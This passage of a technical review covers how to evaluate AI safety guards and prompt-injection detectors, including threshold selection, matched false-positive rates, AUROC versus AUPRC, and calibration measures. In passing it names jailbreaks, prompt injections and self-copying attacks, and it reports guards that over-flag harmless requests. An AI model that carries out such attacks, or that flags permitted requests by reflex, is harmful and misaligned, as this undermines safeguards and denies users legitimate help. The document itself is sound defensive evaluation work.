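How the evaluator records the score can make the clustering look worse. Many services return probabilities only for the most likely tokens, and if the losing verdict isn't among them, the winning one appears to have a probability of exactly 1. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) recovered the missing probabilities for a sample of verdicts and found a median of 10⁻¹⁰ for the losing verdict. It recommends log-odds, the logarithm of one verdict's probability minus the logarithm of the other's. Losing probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰ give log-odds of about 20.7 and 23.0, while the winning probabilities would both round to 1.

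Log-odds can break ties, but the resulting order may still be poor. *Memory Is a Derivation* concludes that the near-binary scores come from the models themselves, and it uses the plain verdicts of two of them because their scores could not support a tuned threshold. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that the verdict probabilities of three Qwen judges tended to be higher when the judge was wrong.

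The objection is therefore right about what the score measures, but the guard still has a weakness, because an operator who needs fewer false alarms has to adjust something, and a score that doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty is little help. The fairest comparison would use the best score available for each guard, chosen on data not used in the comparison.

One candidate is a score produced with less reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared AI judges with and without written reasoning, using scores averaged over the verdict probabilities, and the judges did better without it in 30 of 40 cases. In the Iris evaluation, halving DeepSeek's effort setting raised its detection at the 5% limit from 46.6% to 55.1%, and a lower setting raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 66.1% to 70.6%. GLM's detection fell from 51.2% to 41.2%. DeepSeek at half effort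 still trails GPT-OSS-Safeguard, so the reversal at 5% remains.

Chegini and colleagues had some success averaging a model's scores with and without reasoning. On the dataset where reasoning had helped, the average caught 79.2% of unsupported answers at the 1% false-positive limit, more than either score alone. They did not test this on harmful content.

### Would repeated sampling give finer scores?

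Another option is to run a reasoning guard several times on the same item, with some randomness, and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. A single run allows only two scores, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) leaves single sampled verdicts out of its main comparison. Eight runs allow nine scores, which is still coarse, but they could show uncertainty that the last token's probability doesn't.

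This only works if the verdict varies from run to run, and it seldom does. Na found that two runs of the reasoning guard disagreed on 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of items with images. Na's earlier *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a majority vote over several runs changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs.

These figures don't rule out sampling. If an item gets its less common verdict at least 10% of the time, two runs will disagree on it at least 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). With an average disagreement of 2.5%, up to 14% of items could therefore be this unstable. DeepSeek's 148 false alarms were less than 5% of all the requests in the Iris evaluation. If DeepSeek were as stable as Na's guard, anywhere from none to all of its false alarms could be among the unstable items.

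Repeated sampling can separate false alarms from correct flags only if the false alarms are less stable. An evaluator could test this with fairly little compute by rerunning the guard only on the items it flagged and comparing how often the verdict changes in each group.

Evidence from other tasks is encouraging. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) used majority votes over several chains of reasoning to improve models that check answers to maths problems. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agreement between runs separates right answers from wrong ones in three reasoning models answering exam-style questions. On science subjects, the AUROC for agreement rose from 0.67 with two runs to 0.76 with eight. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 with one run, and averaging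 it with agreement reached 0.80 with two.

AUROC covers all false-positive rates, but a guard needs to score well at low ones. Stated confidence did badly at low false-positive rates in tests by Chegini and colleagues. Token use is a further obstacle. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B averaged 1,758 tokens per item in the Iris evaluation, so eight runs would take about 14,000 tokens to classify one message.

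### Matching a rival's published false-positive rate

An evaluator who can't run a rival guard may still be able to match its published false-positive rate. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes this method for Gate, the authors' company's detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks (text written to hijack an AI system or get around its safety rules). The report is more useful for its method than for its rankings because the vendor is evaluating its own product.

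Goehausen and Sousa chose one global threshold for Gate across all 16 public benchmarks, keeping the pooled false-positive rate to at most 1%. To compare Gate with a rival, they reset the threshold on each dataset to match the rival's published false-positive rate for that dataset. On the deepset dataset, Lakera Guard had a published false-positive rate of 0.7% and an F1 of 82.3%. Gate's F1 was 90.8% at the global threshold and 88.7% at the matched one, so matching reduced its lead from 8.5 points to 6.4.

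Matching false-positive rates can also change which guard scores higher. On BIPIA, a set of 125 items, Gate's F1 was 80.2% at the global threshold, below the 88.0% of a rival, JavelinGuard. Resetting the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0% raised Gate's F1 to 91.9%. The global threshold was higher than this dataset required, so lowering it caught more attacks without adding a false alarm.

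Except in the comparisons with Lakera, the report's main table includes a result at a matched false-positive rate only where resetting the threshold improves Gate's score, so readers don't see the cases where matching would have lowered it. Five of the seven Lakera comparisons aren't true matches. On three datasets, Lakera's false-positive rate was unknown, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's to 1%. The other two datasets contain only harmless items, so the false-positive rate is itself the result, and Goehausen and Sousa report Gate's at its global threshold.

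Even when the false-positive rates truly match, other differences between the evaluations remain. Goehausen and Sousa took the rival guards' figures from publications instead of rerunning the guards, so the test items may differ. They trained Gate on four fifths of the combined benchmarks at a time and tested it on the rest, so Gate had usually seen examples from the same dataset as the test items, an advantage that a rival may not have had.

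At least one of their intervals for smaller rival studies is also too narrow. To account for a rival study's size of 380 items, they drew subsamples of 380 from their own 400 items and got an F1 interval of 0.837 to 0.854. Those subsamples share nearly all their items, so their F1 scores would barely differ however large the real uncertainty was.

The report also proposes a measure of how well one threshold transfers between datasets. Each dataset has its own threshold that gives the target false-positive rate on that dataset alone. The measure is the standard deviation of the differences between these thresholds and the global threshold. A small value suggests that one threshold suits all the datasets.

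This check is sensible but has two weaknesses. Subtracting the same number from every value doesn't change a standard deviation, so the measure wouldn't show that a threshold taken from elsewhere was too low by the same amount on every dataset. It also measures distance on the score scale, which may have little to do with errors. In Gate's five rounds of cross-validation, the best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, yet F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, presumably because few scores lie in that range. For a guard with scores packed near 1, a difference of 0.001 could matter more than that. Reporting the false-positive rate that the global threshold produces on each dataset avoids both weaknesses.

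### Choosing the threshold on the test items

Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that they chose each matched threshold on the same items they then used to measure F1. They call this "double-dipping" and say it slightly overstates Gate's results.

An example shows where the bias comes from. With 200 harmless items and a 1% limit, the lowest permitted threshold is just above the third-highest score, where the guard flags two items. If there are no ties, a new harmless item is equally likely to fall in any of the 201 gaps around the 200 sorted scores, and three of those gaps are above the threshold. The expected false-positive rate on new data is therefore 3/201, or about 1.5%, although the measured rate is exactly 1%. The evaluator therefore reports a detection rate that comes from a looser setting than the stated 1%.

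The bias shrinks as the number of permitted false alarms grows. For the 1,716 harmless requests in the Iris evaluation, the same calculation gives 5.01% on new data, compared with 4.95% in the test. Ovalle and colleagues also chose thresholds on their test items, then checked the effect with five-fold cross-validation, which sets the threshold on four fifths of the conversations and applies it to the rest. They repeated this with 20 random splits, and the detection rates at the 5% limit changed by at most 1.2 points.

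This check is still needed when results are resampled. For some comparisons, Goehausen and Sousa choose the threshold again in every resample, which adds the threshold's uncertainty to the interval but does not remove the bias. They write that Gate's headline result avoids the problem because its threshold came from separate validation data, but elsewhere they describe searching for the 1% threshold on the same predictions that the headline result summarises. With 12,111 items and one threshold, any resulting bias is probably small.

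### Counting false alarms instead of interpolating

Even with a suitable threshold and separate data, the software can report the wrong rate. Xiao rechecked the published results for DonkeyRail, a public classifier that looks for self-copying attacks by measuring how closely an AI agent's reply resembles the records the agent has read. One version had a reported false-positive rate of 0.500 at a threshold of 0.5. Xiao applied that threshold and counted 23 false positives among 1,500 harmless items, a rate of 0.015.

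The software stored the false-positive rate only at thresholds equal to scores that occurred in the data. For any other threshold, it estimated the rate by drawing a straight line between the two nearest stored points. The version with the reported rate of 0.500 was a decision stump, a one-question classifier that can give only two scores. Suppose those scores are 0 and 0.985. A threshold of 0.985 flags 1.5% of harmless items, and a threshold of 0 flags all of them. A threshold of 0.5 flags the same items as 0.985, so its false-positive rate is also 1.5%, but the straight line gives about 50%.

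All 21 published versions had an error in the false-positive rate, the detection rate or both. Not all the errors were this large. The version that Xiao used to test AI agents' replies had a reported rate of 2.2% and a counted rate of 1.9%. The error can be large wherever neighbouring scores are far apart, so guards whose scores cluster near 0 and 1 are especially prone to it.

AUROC doesn't reveal the mistake, because it depends only on the order of the scores, but arithmetic sometimes does. A false-positive rate measured on 1,500 items must be a whole number divided by 1,500, and the reported rate, 0.500036 in full, would require 750.054 false alarms.

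## What threshold-free metrics can and cannot settle

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting a metric that covers all thresholds, usually AUROC or AUPRC. These metrics are useful for answering some questions about a guard's scores. But an operator uses one threshold at a time, and the guard with the higher AUROC can be a much worse choice at that threshold.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

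Suppose a guard gives three harmful items scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three harmless items scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold above 0.9 it flags nothing. As the threshold falls, it flags the harmful item at 0.9, then the harmless one at 0.7, and so on until it flags all six. Each threshold gives an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins these points, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis.

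The area under this curve is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. The example has nine pairs of a harmful and a harmless item. The harmful item at 0.9 outscores all three harmless items, and the other two harmful items outscore two each, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

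A third interpretation of AUROC, and the most useful for guards, is the average detection rate across all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally, as Hand (2009) explains in *Measuring classifier performance*. Rates above 10%, which few services could tolerate, therefore get nine tenths of the weight. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the total, so a guard could have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch nothing until it flags 1% of harmless items.

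### Rescaling the scores changes verdicts but not AUROC

If we square every score in the example, the harmful items score 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, and the harmless ones 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Squaring is strictly increasing for positive numbers, meaning that the higher of two scores stays higher, so AUROC is still 7/9. The same is true of any strictly increasing transformation, such as converting probabilities to log-odds.

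At a threshold of 0.5, however, the classifier flags two harmful items and one harmless item with the original scores, and only one item, which is harmful, with the squared scores.

The main argument for using AUROC to compare guards is that it doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly placed default can't affect the result. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested two public prompt injection detectors, ProtectAI's and DeBERTa-PI, which both use a default threshold of 0.5. On validation data, the threshold with the best F1 was 0.002 for ProtectAI's detector and 0.986 for DeBERTa-PI. Their AUROCs, 0.974 and 0.871, are the same whatever the threshold.

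AUROC can also show that a gain in F1 did not come from better ranking. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) added hand-written rules to a classifier that uses text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). On their largest test set, the rules raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, from 0.715 to 0.730. The reported AUROC was 0.803 with or without the rules, so the rules changed some verdicts without improving the ranking.

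For the same reason, AUROC contains no information about the threshold an operator uses. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for attacks that combine images and text, with an AUROC of about 0.98 on each of three attack datasets. In the paper's threshold test, raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 cut the detection rate from 91.7% to 68.8%. If the test included 218 attacks, which would fit the published rates, the higher threshold missed 50 more attacks and avoided only ten false alarms.

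### When two curves cross

Consider two hypothetical guards with ROC curves made of straight lines. Guard A's curve runs from the bottom left corner to a detection rate of 70% at a 1% false-positive rate, then to the top right corner. Guard B's curve reaches only 10% detection at a 1% false-positive rate but 95% at 10%, then continues to the same corner. The area under each straight piece is its width times its average height:

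A: 0.01 × 0.35 + 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.845

B: 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.525 + 0.90 × 0.975 = 0.925

B's AUROC is 0.08 higher than A's, but at a 1% false-positive rate B detects only a seventh as many harmful requests. On the traffic from the first section, with 1,000 harmful requests a day, A would catch 700 and B 100, and each would raise 9,990 false alarms. The ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 7.6%, so B is the better guard only for operators who can accept a higher rate than that.

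Crossing curves are common. Hand points out that people usually compare classifiers of similar quality, whose curves are likely to cross. Hand also cites a comparison on ten datasets, in which a single classifier was best along the whole curve on only one dataset.

Partial AUROC measures the area under the ROC curve over a chosen range of false-positive rates, such as the 0 to 10% range that Ovalle and colleagues used for Iris. Over that range, A's average detection rate is 68% and B's is 48%. A therefore scores higher, even though B detects more at a false-positive rate of 10%, because partial AUROC still averages over the range. The ranking also depends on the range chosen, and B would score higher over 0 to 20%.

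Papers report partial AUROCs on at least three scales, so published values are easy to misread. A's partial AUROC up to a 10% false positive rate is 0.068 as a plain area, 0.68 as an average detection rate over that range, and 0.83 on a scale where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### AUPRC depends on how common harm is

AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against detection rate, so, like precision, it depends on prevalence. A guard with random scores has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, so 0.5 is a poor result on a balanced test set but an excellent one on a test set where 0.1% of items are harmful.

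Applying the precision formula from the first section along the curves of guards A and B gives these results:

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at a 1% false-positive rate | 70% | 10% |
| Detection at a 10% false-positive rate | 73% | 95% |
| AUROC | 0.845 | 0.925 |
| AUPRC at 50% prevalence | 0.889 | 0.894 |
| AUPRC at 20% prevalence | 0.770 | 0.689 |
| AUPRC at 0.1% prevalence | 0.047 | 0.009 |

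B has a slightly higher AUPRC than A on a balanced test set, but A's is higher at 20% prevalence and about five times B's at 0.1%. When harm is rare, AUPRC depends mostly on what a guard detects at very low false-positive rates. It is therefore a better guide than AUROC for most deployments, provided the evaluator calculates it at a realistic prevalence, because AUPRC from a balanced benchmark can rank the guards in the wrong order.

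AUPRCs from different test sets are also hard to compare. In the tests by Jing and colleagues, the guard VLGuard-13B had an AUROC of 0.505 on all three attack datasets, little better than chance, but its AUPRCs were 0.33, 0.59 and 0.76. For a guard that ranks this badly, such differences mostly reflect the share of attacks in each test set.

Even a good guard can have low precision when attacks are rare. One of the detectors that Shire and Kim trained had an AUPRC of 0.9985 on a test set in which 53% of prompts were attacks. They calculated that, at the threshold they chose, its precision would be 89% if one prompt in ten were an attack and 7% if one in a thousand were.

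### Guards with a single operating point

A guard that returns only verdicts has one operating point, with a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f. Evaluation software will often calculate an AUROC for it anyway, by drawing straight lines from that point to the two corners of the graph. The area is a triangle plus a trapezoid:

fd/2 + (1 − f)(1 + d)/2 = (1 + d − f)/2

This is the average of the share of harmful items that the guard flags and the share of harmless items that it passes. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) calls it macro-accuracy.

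Unlike a real AUROC, this number depends on the threshold. If guard B returned only verdicts, its "AUROC" would be 0.545 at a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate and 0.925 at one that gives 10%. In the six-item example, replacing the scores with verdicts at 0.5 lowers the area from 0.78 to 0.67, although the model is the same. Comparing one guard's verdicts with another guard's full curve therefore usually puts the guard with only verdicts at a disadvantage. Comparing both guards at the same false-positive rate avoids this.

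Published tables don't always make clear whether an AUROC was computed from continuous scores or from verdicts, but identical values can be a clue. VLGuard-13B's AUROC was 0.5048 on three different sets of attacks, each paired with harmless items from the same source. Continuous scores would be unlikely to match to four decimal places. A guard that returned only verdicts and flagged every attack would produce identical values, because only the shared harmless items would affect the AUROC.

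Shire and Kim avoided the problem by giving no AUROC for Llama Guard 3-1B and PromptGuard 2, which they used only for verdicts.

### Does AUROC treat every guard alike?

Hand's objection to AUROC is more basic than the problem of crossing curves. For any ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, each guard has a threshold that minimizes the total harm. An evaluator who doesn't know the ratio could average this minimum harm over a range of plausible ratios. Hand shows that AUROC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that depend on the guard's own scores.

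For one guard, AUROC might give the most weight to cases where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and for another to cases where the two are equally bad. The relative severity of the two errors depends on the deployment, so it should not change with the guard. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights. Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier.

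Flach and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect AUROC as a measure of ranking, since the probability that a harmful item outscores a harmless one means the same thing for every guard. They also reject the assumption that users always find the best threshold for their costs. Suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen item, and that every balance between the two kinds of error is equally likely. The expected loss is then the same function of AUROC for every guard:

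expected loss = (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

By this formula, guard B's lead of 0.08 in AUROC is worth a reduction of 0.04 in expected loss.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, restated the objection without costs but accepted one exception. AUROC does measure classifiers by the same standard if the user will flag a fixed share of all items, as a team with limited time for reviews might, but doesn't yet know what share. Even then, AUROC gives every possible share equal weight, which they consider almost never appropriate. Once the share is known, they recommend counting errors at the threshold that produces it.

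Flach and colleagues successfully defend AUROC against the charge of incoherence, but it is still not a good forecast of a guard's performance in use. A threshold equal to the score of a random test item flags about half of all items on average, and no operator would run a guard that way. More practically, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing thresholds by a method that suits what is known about the deployment, then comparing the expected losses. An operator who knows the highest acceptable false-positive rate can ignore most of the ROC curve.

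### Prompt-injection detectors on different kinds of data

Real detectors can show the same pattern as guards A and B. Akinrele and Gowda trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on data from other sources, repeating the process with three random splits of the training data. One test set paired 339 attacks with 339 harmless prompts from NotInject, a collection that deliberately uses words common in attacks. The table compares a simple classifier based on word frequencies with DeBERTa, a small language model that they trained for the task:

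| | AUROC | AUPRC | Detection at 1% | Detection at 5% | Detection at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.923 | 0.908 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| DeBERTa | 0.878 | 0.864 | 35% | 60% | 64% |

The word-frequency classifier scores higher than DeBERTa on both threshold-free metrics and detects more at a 10% false-positive rate, but DeBERTa detects more at 1% and 5%. The evidence for DeBERTa's advantage at these low rates is weak, because there were only three splits and its detection rate had a standard deviation of 19 points at 1% and 37 points at 5%.

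AUROC was a better guide on a test set that combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. RoBERTa, another small language model, had a slightly higher AUROC than DeBERTa (0.868 against 0.854) and detected more harmful requests at the 1% false-positive limit (44% against 34%), although DeBERTa had a slightly higher macro-F1. So a threshold-free metric can rank classifiers in the same order as their detection rates at a low false-positive rate, even when a metric based on one threshold does not.

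The test data mattered more than the metric in evaluating an off-the-shelf detector from LLM Guard, a security toolkit. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught 33% of attacks on a standard benchmark but 0.3% on a set that included harmless prompts from NotInject.

Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration explains why some detectors with reasonable AUROCs catch so few attacks at strict limits. They did not test this, and the invariance argument counts against it. They read the detection rates from each ROC curve, and no strictly increasing correction to the scores can change that curve. A more likely explanation is bad ranking at the top of the scale, where a few harmless prompts score higher than most attacks. This barely lowers AUROC because it affects only a small share of the pairs of attacks and harmless prompts.

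### Near-perfect AUROC, many false alarms

The harmless items in a test set can matter just as much when AUROC is almost perfect. Shire and Kim trained three kinds of detector five times each and measured AUROC on ordinary test data. They then collected 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. These are the results at a threshold of 0.5:

| | AUROC, ordinary data | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Security-related harmless prompts flagged |
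|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.994 | 5.1% | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 2.5% | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa | 0.998 | 1.2% | 38.3% |

Measuring detection at a low false-positive rate would not have revealed the problem either, because no metric can reflect prompts that aren't in the test set. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, DeBERTa still caught 98.4% of attacks.

Shire and Kim searched the whole range of thresholds for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary data and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the 872 security-related prompts that came from public collections. No detector met both requirements in any training run. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for the word-frequency detector and 28% for DistilBERT.

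In one DeBERTa run, 32% of the security-related prompts scored 0.9 or above, so a threshold high enough to pass them would also pass many attacks. Without the F1 requirement, DistilBERT could reduce false alarms to at most 5% on the full set of security-related prompts, but it then caught only 79% of attacks, and Shire and Kim had to use those prompts' labels to find the threshold.

Rescaling the scores to bring them closer to true probabilities did not change the share of security-related prompts flagged at 0.5. The method divides each logit by a positive number, which cannot move a score across 0.5. Some other increasing transformations could move these prompts below 0.5, but every attack with a lower score would also fall below 0.5, exactly as if the operator had raised the threshold.

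Retraining can improve the ranking, though here the improvement was narrow. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data. For DeBERTa, this cut the false-positive rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 test prompts they had written themselves, which resembled the new training examples. On prompts from public collections, the rate fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%.

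### Which metric to use

The best metric depends on the question:

| Question | Metric |
|---|---|
| Do harmful items usually score above harmless ones? | AUROC |
| Is the ranking good at false-positive rates that a service could accept? | partial AUROC, with its range and scale stated |
| How precise are the flags across thresholds when harm is this common? | AUPRC at the stated prevalence |
| How much harm can the guard catch within a limit on false alarms? | detection rate at that false-positive rate |
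| How does the guard perform as configured? | detection rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use |

An evaluator who has the scores needed to compute AUROC can also report detection rates at several false-positive limits without running the guard again. Readers can then see whether the guard with the higher AUROC also detects more at the false-positive rates they can accept.

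## Measuring whether scores can be read as probabilities

Metrics based on ranking can't show whether a guard's scores match the actual frequency of harm, which is the question of calibration. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, give the standard definition for two classes, which for a guard is:

P(harmful | score = s) = s, for every score s

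An evaluator needs a group of items with similar scores, not just a single item, to check whether scores can be read as probabilities. The result also depends on the dataset, because the share of harmful items at the same score can differ between datasets.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so these forecasts were slightly too low. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison for every bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. For a guard, a point below the diagonal means harm is less common than the scores imply.

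Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the two values, weighted by the number of items in each bin. Suppose a guard gives 100 test items only three different scores:

| Score | Items | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap | Gap × share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

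The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12, or 12%.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines this version of ECE, which compares the score with the frequency of harm. Studies of guards more often compare the guard's confidence in its verdict with the share of verdicts that are correct. A score of 0.1 then counts as 90% confidence in "safe", so the items that scored 0.1 and 0.9 fall into the same bin. The guard is right about 32 + 40 = 72 of those 80 items, or 90%, matching its confidence. Only the middle row still has a gap, and the ECE drops to 0.04.

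The guard hasn't changed, but the eight harmful items that scored 0.1 no longer affect the result. The guard was too confident in "safe" and not confident enough in "harmful", and the two errors cancelled out. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) makes a similar criticism of reliability diagrams that pool different classes. Anyone who wants to read the score as a probability of harm should use the first version.

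ECE also depends on the bins and the sample size. Wide bins can hide gaps that cancel out, while narrow bins may contain so few items that the observed frequencies are noisy. If a perfectly calibrated guard classified 60 items, with its confidence spread evenly over eight bins between 50% and 100%, its measured ECE would still average more than 10%. Real guards usually have very high confidence, which reduces this chance error, but a difference of a few points on a small test set is still weak evidence that one guard is better calibrated than another.

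### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a harmful item counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. Lower is better, and the guard in the example gets 0.128. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses a standard method to split the Brier score into three parts, which for this guard are:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty = 0.016 − 0.134 + 0.246

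The calibration error is the average squared gap between each bin's mean score and its share of harmful items. Resolution is higher when the share of harmful items differs more from bin to bin, which happens when scores separate harmful from harmless items. Uncertainty depends only on prevalence and is 0.56 × 0.44 here.

A guard that gave all 100 items a score of 0.56 would have an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.246, nearly twice that of the guard in the example. The Brier score penalizes a guard that is calibrated but useless. But Brier scores aren't comparable across test sets with different prevalences. If 0.1% of items are harmful, an equally useless guard that gives every item a score of 0.001 has a Brier score of about 0.001.

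A third measure, log loss (or negative log-likelihood), penalises confident mistakes most heavily. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 had almost the same average ECE (12.6% and 12.7%) but log losses of 0.50 and 1.69. Llama Guard 4 must have given some wrong verdicts a probability very close to 1.

### When calibration matters and when ranking is enough

Calibration matters when a score has to mean the same thing outside the guard that produced it. For example, an operator might weigh how bad misses are against how bad false alarms are, and decide to flag anything with at least a 20% chance of harm. A threshold of 0.2 does this only if the guard is calibrated. Otherwise, as Silva Filho and colleagues point out, the operator has to search for the best threshold on labelled data, and search again whenever the relative weight of the two errors changes.

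The same problem arises when an operator combines guards. Suppose 60% of the items that guard P scores at 0.95 are harmful, while 90% of the items that guard Q scores at 0.90 are harmful. A review queue sorted by score would put P's items first, although Q's are much more likely to be harmful. Averaging the two scores or taking the maximum would also give P too much influence.

Ranking is enough if the operator sets the threshold at a quantile of harmless scores, such as the 99th percentile, because then it doesn't matter whether the threshold is 0.04 or 0.9999. Guard X in the first section, which never scores above 0.35, works well this way.

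Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers requires calibrated scores if the rule is to refer every item with less than 80% confidence. If the rule is to refer the least confident 5% of items, the guard's confidence only needs to be lower when it is wrong than when it is right.

### Liu and colleagues' baseline

In 2024, Liu and colleagues set the baseline for later work by measuring the ECE of nine guards on 12 benchmarks of prompts and responses. They grouped verdicts into 15 bins by the guard's confidence in each verdict. Average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On responses it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. Several guards gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified.

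The prompt averages exaggerate the differences between guards. Two of the seven benchmarks in these averages contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that confidently flagged everything would have an ECE near zero on both. Llama Guard's ECE on one of them was 68.1%. Without these two benchmarks, the averages of the six guards that classify prompts range only from 15.5%, for the permissive version of Aegis, to 20.7%. WildGuard's average is 18.1%.

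Liu and colleagues also tested prompts that contained jailbreaks. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these but an ECE of 34.9%, which they present as a warning that accurate verdicts can come with unreliable confidence. Most of the ECE must come from confidence that was too low, unless the two figures rest on different verdicts or labels. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, which leaves at least 21.5 points from underconfidence. The general warning is sound, but these figures are a poor example of overconfidence.

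Later results show how much ECE depends on the test. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 2% to 9% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on ordinary prompts and responses, but 39% to 49% on records of AI agents' actions and on custom policies. Its F1 on the agent records was 9.8%, which means it missed nearly all the harmful ones or raised a great many false alarms, and it assigned high confidence to these errors.

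Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5% for Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's public moderation dataset, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8% on the same dataset. Lek and colleagues also report a lower F1, 66% against 79%. They counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as harmful. If Pham and colleagues counted it as safe, that could explain both differences. A published ECE is hard to interpret without the rule used to turn the guard's labels into probabilities.

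### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares general-purpose language models and dedicated guards on the same items. The benchmark takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven public datasets, nearly 1,400 in total, and about half are harmful. Six general-purpose models chose between option A, which flags the item, and option B, which doesn't. Hu took each model's confidence from the probabilities of the two letters and also asked for a rating from 1 to 10.

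Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, and Llama had the highest, 36.8%. Someone choosing by ECE alone would therefore have picked the model that missed the largest share of harmful items.

Hu then calculated ECE separately for each class. Llama's was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. These figures are useful, but they don't measure calibration in the usual sense. A guard that gives every item a score of 0.7 when 70% of the items are harmful is perfectly calibrated, yet its ECE is 0.30 on the harmful items and 0.70 on the harmless ones. Llama's ECE is low on harmful items mostly because it confidently flagged nearly everything.

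Some of that behaviour came from the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters so that B meant "flag", Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, while OLMo's rate on a set of moral judgments rose from 3% to 73%. The results therefore apply to a particular combination of model and prompt, and an operator who writes a different prompt should repeat the measurements.

Hu tested four dedicated guards on six of the seven datasets, leaving out the moral judgments because they fall outside what content guards are meant to detect:

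| | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Mean of the general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model and were better calibrated. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage, because their training data overlaps with the datasets of the same names. Without the results affected by this overlap, the guards' average ECE was 13%, still well below the general-purpose average of 20.5%. The guards compare less well with the largest general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B, which had an ECE of 12.6% across all seven datasets, lower than Llama Guard 3's or ShieldGemma's across six.

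ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of its misses are items it was never meant to flag. These misses also raise its ECE, because a confident "safe" verdict counts as a confident error when the dataset labels the item harmful under a broader definition than ShieldGemma's.

### Does confidence identify the items that need review?

Hu also tested what happens when human reviewers take the items on which a model is least confident. The table gives the error rate on the items left to the model:

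| | ECE | No review | Least confident 20% reviewed | Least confident 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6% | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
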